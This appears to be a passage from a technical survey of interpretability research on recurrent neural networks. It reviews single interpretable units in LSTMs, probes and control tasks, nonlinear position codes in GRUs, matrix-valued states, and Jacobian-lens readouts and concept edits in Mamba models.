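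The counting limit does not explain the failures, because the recurrent state is easily large enough to store the tokens. In the 130M model, the state consists of 24 layers with 1,536 × 16 numbers each, or about 590,000 numbers. Even at 15.6 bits per token, 256 tokens contain only about 4,000 bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per number. However, a model trained to predict text may not use that space to store the tokens.

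The decoder may be at fault. It is itself a Mamba model, so the state it receives can decay as it generates text, and information about the end of the text has to survive until the decoder reaches that point. The larger original model was also paired with a larger decoder, so either could explain the improvement from 50.8% to 22.7%.

The clearest sign that the decoders cannot handle unfamiliar text comes from a test in which the text was a single token repeated many times. The decoders usually produced the right token, but for every length above 4 they most often kept repeating it until they reached the limit of 300 tokens. Each decoder had been trained on texts of only one length, so it could have learned when to stop without using the state. The failure to stop therefore suggests a problem with the decoder rather than information missing from the state. Random numbers are also unfamiliar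 text, so the score of 0.5 on them may exaggerate how much information the state has lost.

One can test for loss without rebuilding the text by running the original model on two texts that differ in a single number and comparing the final states. In the first layer, the difference between the two states shrinks by the factor $A_k$ at each later step, because the later tokens are the same. The first few steps are an exception, because a short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens. If $A_k$ is 0.99 throughout, 8% of the difference remains after 250 tokens. If it is 0.9, the remaining fraction is about $4 \times 10^{-12}$, which rounding would erase.

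If the two final states are identical in every layer, no decoder can recover from them which number the text contained. If they clearly differ, they still contain information that separates the two numbers, even if the decoder of Hossain and colleagues gets both wrong. To test whether the difference affects the model's predictions, one can add the same continuation to both texts, such as a question about the number, and compare the predictions. If the predictions are the same for every continuation, the two histories are equivalent for prediction, even though their states differ.

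## Single units with a clear meaning

A network that has to close every quotation mark it opens must distinguish input sequences that end inside a quotation from those that end outside one. It could record this difference along a direction that combines hundreds of units, or in a single unit. Several studies of LSTMs from 2015 to 2019 found single units that appear to record such differences on their own. These units are the best evidence against the view that single units can't be interpreted.

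For a unit that seems to encode a feature, we need to ask whether its value follows the feature, whether other units also carry the feature, and whether changing the unit changes the output as expected. A unit can pass the first test and fail the third. Suppose two units both have the value 1 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and the network chooses a plural verb when their sum is above 0.5. Each unit follows the feature perfectly, but setting either one to 0 after a plural subject leaves a sum of 1, so the verb stays plural. Someone who removed units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

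### Quotation marks, line lengths and brackets

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. To find patterns, they coloured each character by the value of one cell. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell slowly until the line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets after an *if*. Another cell's value rose with the indentation of the code.

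The quotation cell could hold its value for about 230 characters. Training passed error signals back over at most 100 characters, so the network could not have learned directly from quotations that long. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells first develop on shorter patterns and then generalize to longer ones.

The paper does not report what share of cells have a readable pattern. Karpathy informally estimated about 5% that same year. Without a fixed criterion, any such figure depends on which patterns the observer recognizes.

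The coloured passages show that these cells follow their features in the examples. However, Karpathy and colleagues did not measure how often the cells were wrong, check whether other cells carried the same features, or alter any cell to see whether the output changed. They did compare their best LSTM with a model that sees only the last 20 characters. The LSTM gave higher probabilities to closing brackets and to line breaks, which came about every 70 characters in the novel. This is strong evidence that the network tracks brackets and line length, but it does not show which cells do this.

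### Searching for passages that activate the same units

LSTMVis, the program by Strobelt and colleagues, makes the search for readable units more systematic:

1. The user selects a few words, such as "a little prince", and a threshold, such as 0.3.
2. The program finds all units whose values are at or above the threshold throughout the selection. The user can also require these units to be below the threshold just before or after it.
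3. It searches a large text collection for passages in which the same units are active throughout. If the selected units are 3, 17 and 42, a passage that activates all three ranks above one that activates only two. If two passages tie, the one that activates fewer additional units comes first.
4. It displays the 50 best matches, along with annotations such as parts of speech.

The user can then judge whether the matches share the property that prompted the selection. In an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, selecting "a very marked improvement" returned only noun phrases, although they began with different words, and selecting "has invited" returned verb phrases.

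Strobelt and colleagues note that the tool cannot confirm a hypothesis by itself, so they recorded the active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the Penn Treebank. A plot of these patterns along their main directions of variation separated the two kinds of phrase, but this result concerns sets of units. In text and biological sequences, they rarely found a single unit with a clear meaning, apart from units for quotation marks, brackets and commas.

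Music gave better results. The researchers trained an LSTM on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs and found single units that switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. They attribute this to the data's more regular long-term structure.

### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model read one byte at a time and learned only to predict the next. The researchers then fitted linear classifiers to its final cell state and noticed that one unit corresponded closely to sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

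Radford and colleagues took this small difference to suggest that the unit contains almost all of the model's information about sentiment. But the difference would be just as small if the other units contained the same information a second time. To tell these cases apart, one has to remove the sentiment unit and test what remains. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the released model. They trained classifiers on different sets of units and obtained these accuracies:

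| Units used | Film sentences (SST) | Film sentences (MR) | Product reviews | Full film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |

In all four collections, a classifier using all the other units was more accurate than one using the sentiment unit alone. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets beat the sentiment unit on SST. A set of 100 units has an advantage over a single unit, but the result still shows that information about sentiment is widespread in the state. They also argue that the sentiment unit can make a classifier worse, because accuracy on SST rose by 0.11 percentage points without it. This is weak evidence, since the rise amounts to two sentences if they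 used the standard test set of 1,821.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier's input, after the network had read the text normally. The unit had still influenced the other units at every step, so some of their information about sentiment may have come from it. To find out how much, one could hold the unit at a neutral value while the network reads, then train the classifier on the other units.

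Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the model generated reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1, although the negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest these may appear because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. They printed samples but did not count how often the method worked. The experiment shows that the unit can influence the sentiment of the output, but does not rule out that other units influence it too.

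It is less clear what the unit tracks. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment, which may differ from the sentiment of the review as a whole. When Donnelly and Roegiest added *Wonderful* to the end of every test sentence in SST, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. If the two classes are about equally common, calling every sentence positive would be about as accurate. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word made little difference, but adding ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. For classifiers that used the average state over the whole text, one added word had almost no effect, and ten lowered accuracy by about three points.

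This test used the whole final state, so it does not isolate the sentiment unit. But the unit had a noticeably large weight in the classifier and was probably part of the problem. If so, a label such as "the sentiment of the review" would overstate what its final value encodes.

The sentiment unit does not seem to be an accident of one training run. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the model and also found one, but with the opposite sign. They report that NVIDIA's reproduction had the same result.

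### Two units for singular and plural

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough study of single units in this group. It tested an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. After "The boys near the car", the next verb should be *greet* rather than *greets*, although the nearest noun is singular. The model passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

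Lakretz and colleagues tested the model on 600 sentences of each kind and then repeated the test for each of the 1,300 units, with that unit fixed at zero. Two units in the second layer stood out:

| Beginning of sentence | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
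| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | little change | little change |

("Little change" means that accuracy fell by less than the 10% cutoff.) Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only after plural subjects, and removing unit 988 did so only after singular ones. Removing any other single unit did not consistently bring accuracy down to around chance when the second noun differed in number from the subject.

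Both units stay strongly negative from the subject to the verb when the subject has the grammatical number that the unit encodes, so an LSTMVis-style search with a positive threshold would miss them. Their output weights for singular and plural verbs are also clearly separated, which explains how they affect the choice of verb.

In simple sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", removing unit 776 or unit 988 did not reduce accuracy, so other units must also encode the subject's number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear readout on all the other units at the moment the model read the subject, then tested it on later words. The readout worked for a few words but gave the wrong answer at the second noun whenever that noun differed in number from the subject. Ten units in the second layer each behaved this way. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on simple sentences more than removing random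 sets of ten.

These ten units follow the number of the latest noun, whereas units 776 and 988 follow the number of the subject. In "The boy greets", the subject is also the latest noun, so all twelve units would look like subject-number units. Only sentences in which the subject and the latest noun differ in number can show which feature a unit follows.

The weights suggest how the network protects the subject's number from the second noun. Another unit, 1150, has a positive value from the subject until the verb. Its exceptionally strong weights to both number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their stored values and the second noun does not change them. However, removing unit 1150 alone did not bring accuracy down to chance, so other units probably help to control these gates.

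Lakretz and colleagues also identified a group of units, including unit 1150, from which they could predict the grammatical depth of each word. Removing the group reduced accuracy in most sentences with an intervening noun. These units affect agreement by controlling or supporting the storage of number, so a change in the output after removing a unit does not by itself show that the unit carries number.

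Fixing a unit at zero does not always delete its information. In the mechanism that Lakretz and colleagues describe, the singular unit stores a negative value after a singular subject and a value near zero after a plural one. This would explain why setting the unit to zero harms only singular sentences. A more direct test would replace the unit's value with the one it takes in a sentence whose subject has the opposite number, then check whether the predicted verb changes.

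Still, the number units pass more of the tests than the sentiment unit or Karpathy's cells. They track a precisely defined feature, and the output depends on them when other units fail. Lakretz and colleagues also report replicating the main findings in models with different starting weights and settings.

### Whether readable units matter more than others

The units that are easiest to understand are not necessarily the most important ones. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in image networks without recurrence. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which is high if the unit responds much more strongly to one class of images than to the others, and compared it with the loss of accuracy when they removed the unit. In networks that recognize handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.095. Removing a highly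 selective unit often had almost no effect. In larger image networks, removing selective groups of units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

The number units do not contradict this result, because a weak correlation across all units allows a few to be both readable and important. Overall accuracy can also hide what a unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that single units in image networks often matter for just a few classes. They were more specialized in this way than random directions, but their advantage in overall accuracy was small. Similarly, Lakretz and colleagues found that removing unit 988 had little effect across a mixed collection of natural sentences, although the unit was crucial for sentences like "The boy near the cars".

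Redundancy can also hide a unit's role, as in the example with two identical units. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding when they removed one unit at a time, but when they removed several together, selective units were slightly more important than others. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) lists further studies with conflicting results, including Donnelly and Roegiest's, and suggests that their reliance on removing single units could explain the conflict.

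Any removal experiment is also limited because, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* points out, the rest of the network developed while the unit was present. If accuracy collapses without the unit, this particular network depends on it, but a network trained without it might have stored the same information elsewhere.

### How many matches chance produces

Anyone who compares enough units with enough features will find some that match. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that automates the comparison. The user writes functions that each mark a feature in the text, for example with a 1 for each character of a certain keyword and a 0 elsewhere. The system then scores every unit against every function. The main example is a 500-unit LSTM that completes database queries.

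Suppose that we compare 500 units with 200 features, none of which the network represents, and that our test wrongly reports a match 1% of the time. The expected number of false matches is

$$500 \times 200 \times 0.01 = 1{,}000$$

This averages two false labels per unit. If the 200 tests on a unit are independent, the probability of at least one false match is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. To expect only 0.05 false matches in total, we would have to lower the error rate of each test from one in a hundred to one in two million.

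The true error rate can be much higher than the nominal one if the test treats neighbouring tokens as independent. With 10,000 independent observations, the strongest of 100,000 chance correlations would be only about 0.045. But a feature such as being inside a quotation stays the same for many tokens, and so does the value of a slow unit. If 10,000 tokens provide only as much evidence as 100 independent observations, the strongest chance correlation would be about 0.43, and about 240 of the 100,000 would exceed 0.3 in absolute value.

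Retesting the matches found in one text on another text should remove most of the false ones and keep most of the genuine ones. If 1% of false matches pass each retest, 1,000 false matches from the first text fall, on average, to about 10 after the second text and 0.1 after the third.

Chance can't explain the sentiment unit's 92% accuracy. If all 4,096 units guessed at random on 1,000 reviews, the best would be right about 56% of the time. Chance can't explain the number units either. Removing unit 776 reduced accuracy by 44 points in one case, while an accuracy measured on 600 independent sentences has a standard error of at most about 2 points. The sentences share a small vocabulary, so they are not fully independent, but the drop is too large for that to matter. There is no comparable calculation for Karpathy's cells, because he and his colleagues found them by looking and did not record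 how many patterns they considered.

### Labels that hold in only one text collection

A unit's label can be wrong however many tests it passes on one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and Yuan (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single units in BERT, a transformer. The top sentences for unit 221 in one collection suggested that it had learned to detect song titles, but its top sentences in a collection from Wikipedia had nothing to do with them. They found that the apparent meaning of units in BERT often changed in this way, and they advise researchers to use several collections.

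A polysemantic unit can easily appear to have a single meaning. Suppose that a unit has the value 0.9 for *thou* and *thee*, 0.8 for cooking instructions, and lower values for everything else. Its top twenty examples from a collection of plays would all contain archaic pronouns, and its top twenty from a collection of cookbooks would all be recipes. Either list would look convincing, and a second sample of plays would support the same label as the first. Even a mixed collection might yield only pronouns, because they have the highest values. To discover the recipes, a researcher would need to look at examples from the middle of the range.

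A label can also be too narrow. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a unit that researchers had labelled "horse racing". When they generated new contexts for the unit, they found that it responded to racing in general. The original examples were correct but included too few other kinds of racing.

The problem is more serious for some kinds of unit than for others. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies units that promote a specific next token, and argues that they are more likely to behave consistently than those Bolukbasi and colleagues examined. The top examples for each unit also came from at least two different parts of a mixed text collection, which makes a shared pattern more informative. But the paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a unit reached its highest values in only one kind of text.

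Researchers have tested some of the recurrent units in this section on more varied text than others. They tested the sentiment unit on four collections, all of them reviews. The evidence for the number units includes both constructed and natural sentences. Karpathy and colleagues found their cells in networks trained on one novel and one body of code, so a cell that tracks quotation marks in *War and Peace* might do something else in a newspaper.

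### Conditions that seem to favour readable units

The clearest experimental evidence comes from the small networks described earlier, which keep running totals of several signals. Mixing disappeared only when each signal had its own units for both input and output. Separate connections can therefore produce units with a clear meaning, but ordinary language models do not have such connections.

Single units also seem more likely to have a clear meaning when the network must store information for a long time. Karpathy's cells tracked features over long stretches of text. In the network of Lakretz and colleagues, only two units carried the subject's number past another noun, while at least ten others tracked the number of the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the demands of long-distance agreement produced the two kinds of unit. Their comparison is consistent with this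 explanation, but a direct test would require training networks on texts with more and less long-distance agreement and counting the units that carry the subject's number.

There is weaker evidence that regular data make single units easier to interpret. Strobelt and colleagues saw clearer single units for chord progressions than for most features of text, but they judged this by eye, using different networks on different data.

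Radford and colleagues further conjecture that a feature may get its own unit if it is very useful for predicting what comes next, as sentiment is in a product review. They also conjecture that an LSTM's gates make features more likely to line up with units, because the gates act on each unit separately. This would fit the argument that gates give an LSTM preferred coordinates. But gates do not seem to be enough to guarantee this alignment. In the LSTM that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained to classify reviews, the values of single units looked hard to interpret at a glance, although the whole state encoded sentiment along a line.

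All the recurrent units with clear meanings in these studies come from LSTMs at least seven years old, the largest of which had 4,096 units. If the conjecture about gates is right, such units should be less common in Mamba-2's states, because its decay favours no particular coordinates. One could test this by training an LSTM and a Mamba-2 model on the same reviews and comparing the best single unit in each with the best of many random directions.

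## Reading directions and whole states instead of units

A feature that has no unit of its own may still correspond to a direction in the hidden state. Mamba-2's decay favours no particular coordinates, so there is little reason to expect its features to align with single units. A linear probe finds a feature's direction by learning one weight for every unit, so it works however the feature is spread across them.

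### How much a probe learns by itself

A probe is a trained model, so its accuracy depends on what it has learned as well as on the hidden state. If a state contained only the identity of the current word, a large enough probe could still label parts of speech accurately by memorizing a label for each word. One safeguard is to choose the task carefully, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, cite a 2018 study by Hupkes and colleagues as an example. Hewitt and Liang themselves give the same probe a second task that it can solve only by memorizing.

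They used ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read text in both directions, and trained probes to assign one of 45 parts of speech to each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45. If *dog* gets the label "adverb", it is an adverb in every sentence. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

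| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes were almost equally accurate on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, the most common way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

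Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe with both the linguistic task and the control task.

High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to be. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks, that a representation cannot encode random labels. Its probe scored 74.48% on these labels, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A vector that identifies a word contains what is needed to look up the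 word's random label, so the linear probe's 71.2% partly reflects what ELMo encodes.

Selectivity also doesn't show that the network used context to determine a word's part of speech. Many words are almost always the same part of speech, and a probe could learn general patterns among them without memorizing each word. A stricter test would score the probe only on words such as *trick*, which can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence.

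The control task also has to preserve any shortcut available to the probe, which for a hidden state may be its position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a transformer's hidden state into another run would succeed. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, so they had learned something besides position. The same control would suit a recurrent state because many of its features change steadily through the text.

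### Position stored as size

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a case where linear methods fail even though the network has all the information. They trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read and then repeat up to nine tokens drawn at random from a set of 30. Even the smallest network repeated 95% of sequences without error.

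The researchers first tested whether each position in the sequence had its own directions, by exchanging parts of two hidden states:

1. Run the GRU on two sequences, such as "x d y c" and "b q a r".
2. Apply a learned rotation to both final states, after which each dimension belongs to at most one position.
3. In the first state, replace the dimensions for positions 1 and 3 with those from the second state.
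4. Undo the rotation and let the GRU write out the sequence. If the dimensions hold what they should, it writes "b d a c".

They then repeated the test with dimensions for pairs of neighbouring tokens. A third kind of edit replaced a token by subtracting its vector from the state and adding the vector of a different token, with both scaled by a factor that depended on the position. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced exactly the right sequence:

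| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Directions for each pair of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Scaled token vectors | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The small networks used the same direction for a token at every position and recorded the position in the size of its vector. To see how this works, take two tokens, A with the vector (1, 0) and B with the vector (0, 1). Let the network add the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of its size:

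| Sequence | A A | A B | B A | B B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | (1.1, 0) | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.1, 1.0) | (0, 1.1) |

The first token is A whenever unit 1 is above 0.5, but no cutoff on any weighted sum of the units can separate states whose second token is A from those whose second token is B. This is because all four states lie on one straight line, and the second token alternates between A and B along it.

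A decoder can still read the sequence in steps. It identifies the first token and subtracts that token's vector, which leaves a tenth of the second token's vector. The GRU can do the same because it receives each token it outputs as its next input. GRUs of the same size that did not receive their own outputs again had separate directions for each position, so small size alone does not explain the code.

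In the example, adding (0.1, −0.1) changes the second token from B to A whatever the first token is. Moving the state along this direction can therefore edit the second token, although a linear probe cannot read that token along any direction. The state is still a sum of one vector per token, as in ordinary superposition, but the vectors for different positions are parallel. This resembles the two-unit networks of Sharma and colleagues in which a trace shrank with age but kept its direction.

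For the 64-unit GRUs, a linear probe failed to recover the sequence, and so did a probe that had a hidden layer and predicted all the tokens at once. A probe that removed tokens one at a time was 98% accurate, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first two that the state had lost the sequence.

The scaled edits also worked on the largest GRUs, which do have separate directions for each position. The success of these edits is therefore not enough to show that a network stores position as size. The evidence that small GRUs do so also depends on the other edits failing. Csordás and colleagues also point out that such a code suits recalling items in a fixed order but not accessing an arbitrary item. They did not look for it in state-space models, and it is unclear whether it would be useful in language models.

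### Finding subspaces in the weights

Probes and edits start from hidden states, but researchers can also look for meaningful subspaces in the weights. In *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) studied plain recurrent networks that read several vectors of +1s and −1s and then had to continue the sequence by a fixed linear rule. They proposed that such a network divides its state into subspaces that each hold one vector. At every step, the recurrent matrix copies each subspace's vector into the next subspace and fills the last one with the newly computed vector.

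This proposal predicts the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix, which are the same in any basis, so they can match the prediction even if no subspace lines up with any unit. In networks of 64 and 128 units that had learned the tasks, the eigenvalues' angles were within about 0.01 radians of the prediction on average. In one exception, with 64 units on one task, the networks were 97% accurate but their recurrent matrices had a lower rank than predicted, which the researchers attribute to superposition.

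Matching eigenvalues show that a network could work as proposed in some set of coordinates, but not which inputs the subspaces hold at a given moment. However, the proposal is consistent with the results of Lei and colleagues, who trained classifiers on hidden states and found that objects moved from one subspace to the next as they aged.

### States that are matrices

Many recent recurrent layers carry a matrix from token to token. Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, describe the common form. Each token produces a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$, and the layer adds their product to the state. To read the state, a later token multiplies it by a query vector $q$. Leaving out decay,

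$$S = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad S q = \sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\, v_i$$

Mamba's update fits this form, with $B$ acting as the key and $C$ as the query. The number in row $a$ and column $b$ of the state is the sum, over all tokens, of entry $a$ of the value times entry $b$ of the key. Every token therefore contributes to every number in the matrix, except where the corresponding entry of its key or value is zero. A single number means little without the others, because the layer never reads it on its own.

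Suppose that two keys of length 1 have an overlap of 0.3, for instance $k_1$ = (1, 0) and $k_2$ = (0.3, 0.954). Let the values be $v_1$ = (1, 2) and $v_2$ = (3, −1). The state is then

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1.9 & 2.86 \\ 1.7 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query $k_1$ returns the first column, (1.9, 1.7). This is $v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$, the value we want plus interference from the other one. The interference comes from the query, since the state still contains both values intact. The query (1, −0.314) is perpendicular to $k_2$, so it returns exactly $v_1$, which is (1, 2).

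A researcher who knows all the keys can construct such a query for every token if the keys are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are no more tokens than entries in a key. With more tokens, some interference is unavoidable. Small overlaps between keys add up, as they do for other features in superposition. With random keys of 128 entries and 100 other tokens in the state, all with unrelated values of the same magnitude, the interference is typically about 88% as large as the value being read. Trained keys may interfere less, and decay reduces the interference from old tokens.

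Some layers reduce interference when they write. The delta rule first reads what the state returns for the new key and then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top$$

Here $\beta_t$, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much of the difference the layer writes. In the example, the state returns $0.3\,v_1$ for $k_2$ before the second write. With $\beta = 1$, the layer writes $v_2 - 0.3\,v_1$, and the query $k_2$ then returns exactly $v_2$. The query $k_1$ returns $0.91\,v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$, so the older value is still mixed with the newer one. If two tokens have the same key, the second value replaces the first instead of being added to it. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) sets out the gated version of the rule, in which the layer also shrinks the old state at every step.

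The delta rule makes it harder to divide the state among tokens. The second write in the example contains $-0.3\,v_1$, so what a token adds depends on what the state already held.

*SPARE* (2026) offers practical evidence that directions describe matrix states better than single coordinates do. It found that the states of linear-attention layers are low-rank, so a few directions account for most of their content. For the same amount of memory, compressing the states onto a subspace preserved retrieval better than deleting coordinates did. The method is meant to speed up text generation, and it does not show what the directions mean.

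### A lens for the recurrent state

Besides its recurrent states, a Mamba model has a residual stream like a transformer's, which is a vector for each token that each layer adds to and passes on. Researchers can therefore apply many methods developed for transformers with little change. According to Wang and Reid, a 2024 study by Paulo, Marshall and Belrose showed that some of these methods carry over to recurrent language models. The methods tested included steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations to change its output, and the tuned lens, which learns to translate a middle layer's vectors into predictions of the next word.

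Wang and Reid extended a newer method, the Jacobian lens, to the recurrent state. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which here measure how a small change in each number of the state changes the model's final vectors for the current and later tokens. They averaged these matrices over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. To read a state, they multiplied it by the average matrix and applied the model's own output layer, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

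The lens is not trained on labels, so it cannot memorize answers as a probe can. But it averages derivatives over many contexts, so effects with opposite signs can cancel, as they can in the expected response.

The tests used prompts in which the model has to work out something the text does not mention. For example, one prompt asks which country borders the state where the Space Needle is located. The answer is Canada, and the intermediate concept is *Seattle*. There were six families of tasks: multi-step questions like this one, multilingual mapping, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, word association and typo correction. A concept that the lens ranked first in any layer scored 1, a concept ranked tenth scored about 0.5, and a concept ranked 100th or lower scored 0. These are the average scores for Mamba-2:

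| Task family | State, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, Jacobian lens | Residual stream, tuned lens | Permuted state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.441 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.615 | 0.362 | 0.446 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.666 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
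| Typo correction | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.279 | 0.040 |

The state scored higher than the residual stream in all six families. On typos, the gap is large whichever lens is used on the residual stream. On order of operations, the state scored 0.795 and the residual stream 0.460, but much of that gap arises because the Jacobian lens reads the residual stream poorly; the tuned lens reached 0.666 there. Scaling the readouts of the state and the residual stream to the same size and adding them gave a higher score than either alone in every family except association, so each contains something that the lens misses in the other.

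For the last column, Wang and Reid permuted the numbers in the state before applying the lens. This control matters because the score takes the best rank from 63 layers, which gives every concept many chances to rank high by accident. Most of the permuted scores are close to zero, but for poetry the permuted state scored 0.049, about half as much as the real one, so the lens recovered little there. Using real states from other prompts in the same family would be a harder test. It would show, for example, how much of an arithmetic score comes from words that are likely in any arithmetic prompt.

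The results were weaker in other models. In one version of Mamba-3, the state beat the residual stream in only four of the six families, even though the comparison used the better of two state lenses for each family.

The state lens can also follow a concept through a text. In one layer of Mamba-2, it ranked *Seattle* first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, *Seattle* dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the last token. For a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, however, *May* became readable in the residual stream but never entered the state lens's top 100. Mamba-2 answered both questions correctly.

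To test memory more broadly, the researchers gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many of the words read so far were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the average was 7.5 words for Mamba-1 and 6.7 for Mamba-2. Mamba-2's count fell to 3.1 when they read only 23 of its layers instead of 63, so the counts depend on the lens and don't measure the models' memory capacity. Some words may also be counted by chance. The one list printed in full consists of 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities, and a state that recorded only that the text was listing cities could put a few of the right ones in the top five. Counting the cities in the top five that were not on the list would show how often this happens.

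### Naming a concept and reasoning with it

Wang and Reid then edited the states to find out whether the directions affect what the model does. For a prompt that asks for the name of a country, where the model would have answered *Canada*, they tried to make it answer *Brazil*. An existing method swaps the state's components along the two words' directions. This backfires if the component for *Brazil* is already the larger one, because the swap then reduces it. Their own method always moves the state towards the new word. If $a$ and $b$ are the directions for the old and new words, both of length 1, the edited state is

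$$x' = x + |x \cdot a|\,(b - a)$$

They counted a success if the new word entered the top five predictions for the next token. In a second test, the model had to use the new concept. If the edit replaces *Einstein* with *Newton* in a question about a first name, the right answer becomes *Isaac*. These are the results of editing only the recurrent state:

| Model | New word in the top five | New answer given |
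|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 290 of 446 (65%) | 1 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 258 of 335 (77%) | 2 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 662 of 728 (91%) | 16 of 90 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 489 of 621 (79%) | 5 of 90 |

Random directions of the same size almost never brought the new word into the top five, so the effect of the lens directions is real. But the lens direction for *Brazil* is, by construction, the one that most increases the model's tendency to output *Brazil* on average. Moving the state along it could therefore produce the word even if the model had never used that direction to represent the country.

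The second test is harder to pass this way, and most edits failed it. Only Mamba-3 clearly improved on the unedited models, which gave the new answer at most once in 90 trials. Editing the residual stream as well reduced Mamba-3's successes from 16 to 0. After both edits, the models often gave the new concept itself as the answer, for instance *Newton* instead of *Isaac*. The edits may have pushed the word into the output before the models could use it in the next step of their reasoning.

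Some of the failures have causes other than the edits. The models answered only 20 to 49 of the 90 original questions correctly, and they may have been unable to answer the edited questions either. The edits to Mamba-1's state also covered fewer layers in the second test than in the first.

The researchers also removed up to ten of the lens directions that best described Mamba-2's state, in all 33 middle layers. All 37 previously correct answers remained correct. Either the answers did not depend on what the lens read from the state, or the model had another copy of that information, perhaps in the residual stream.

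### Sparse autoencoders

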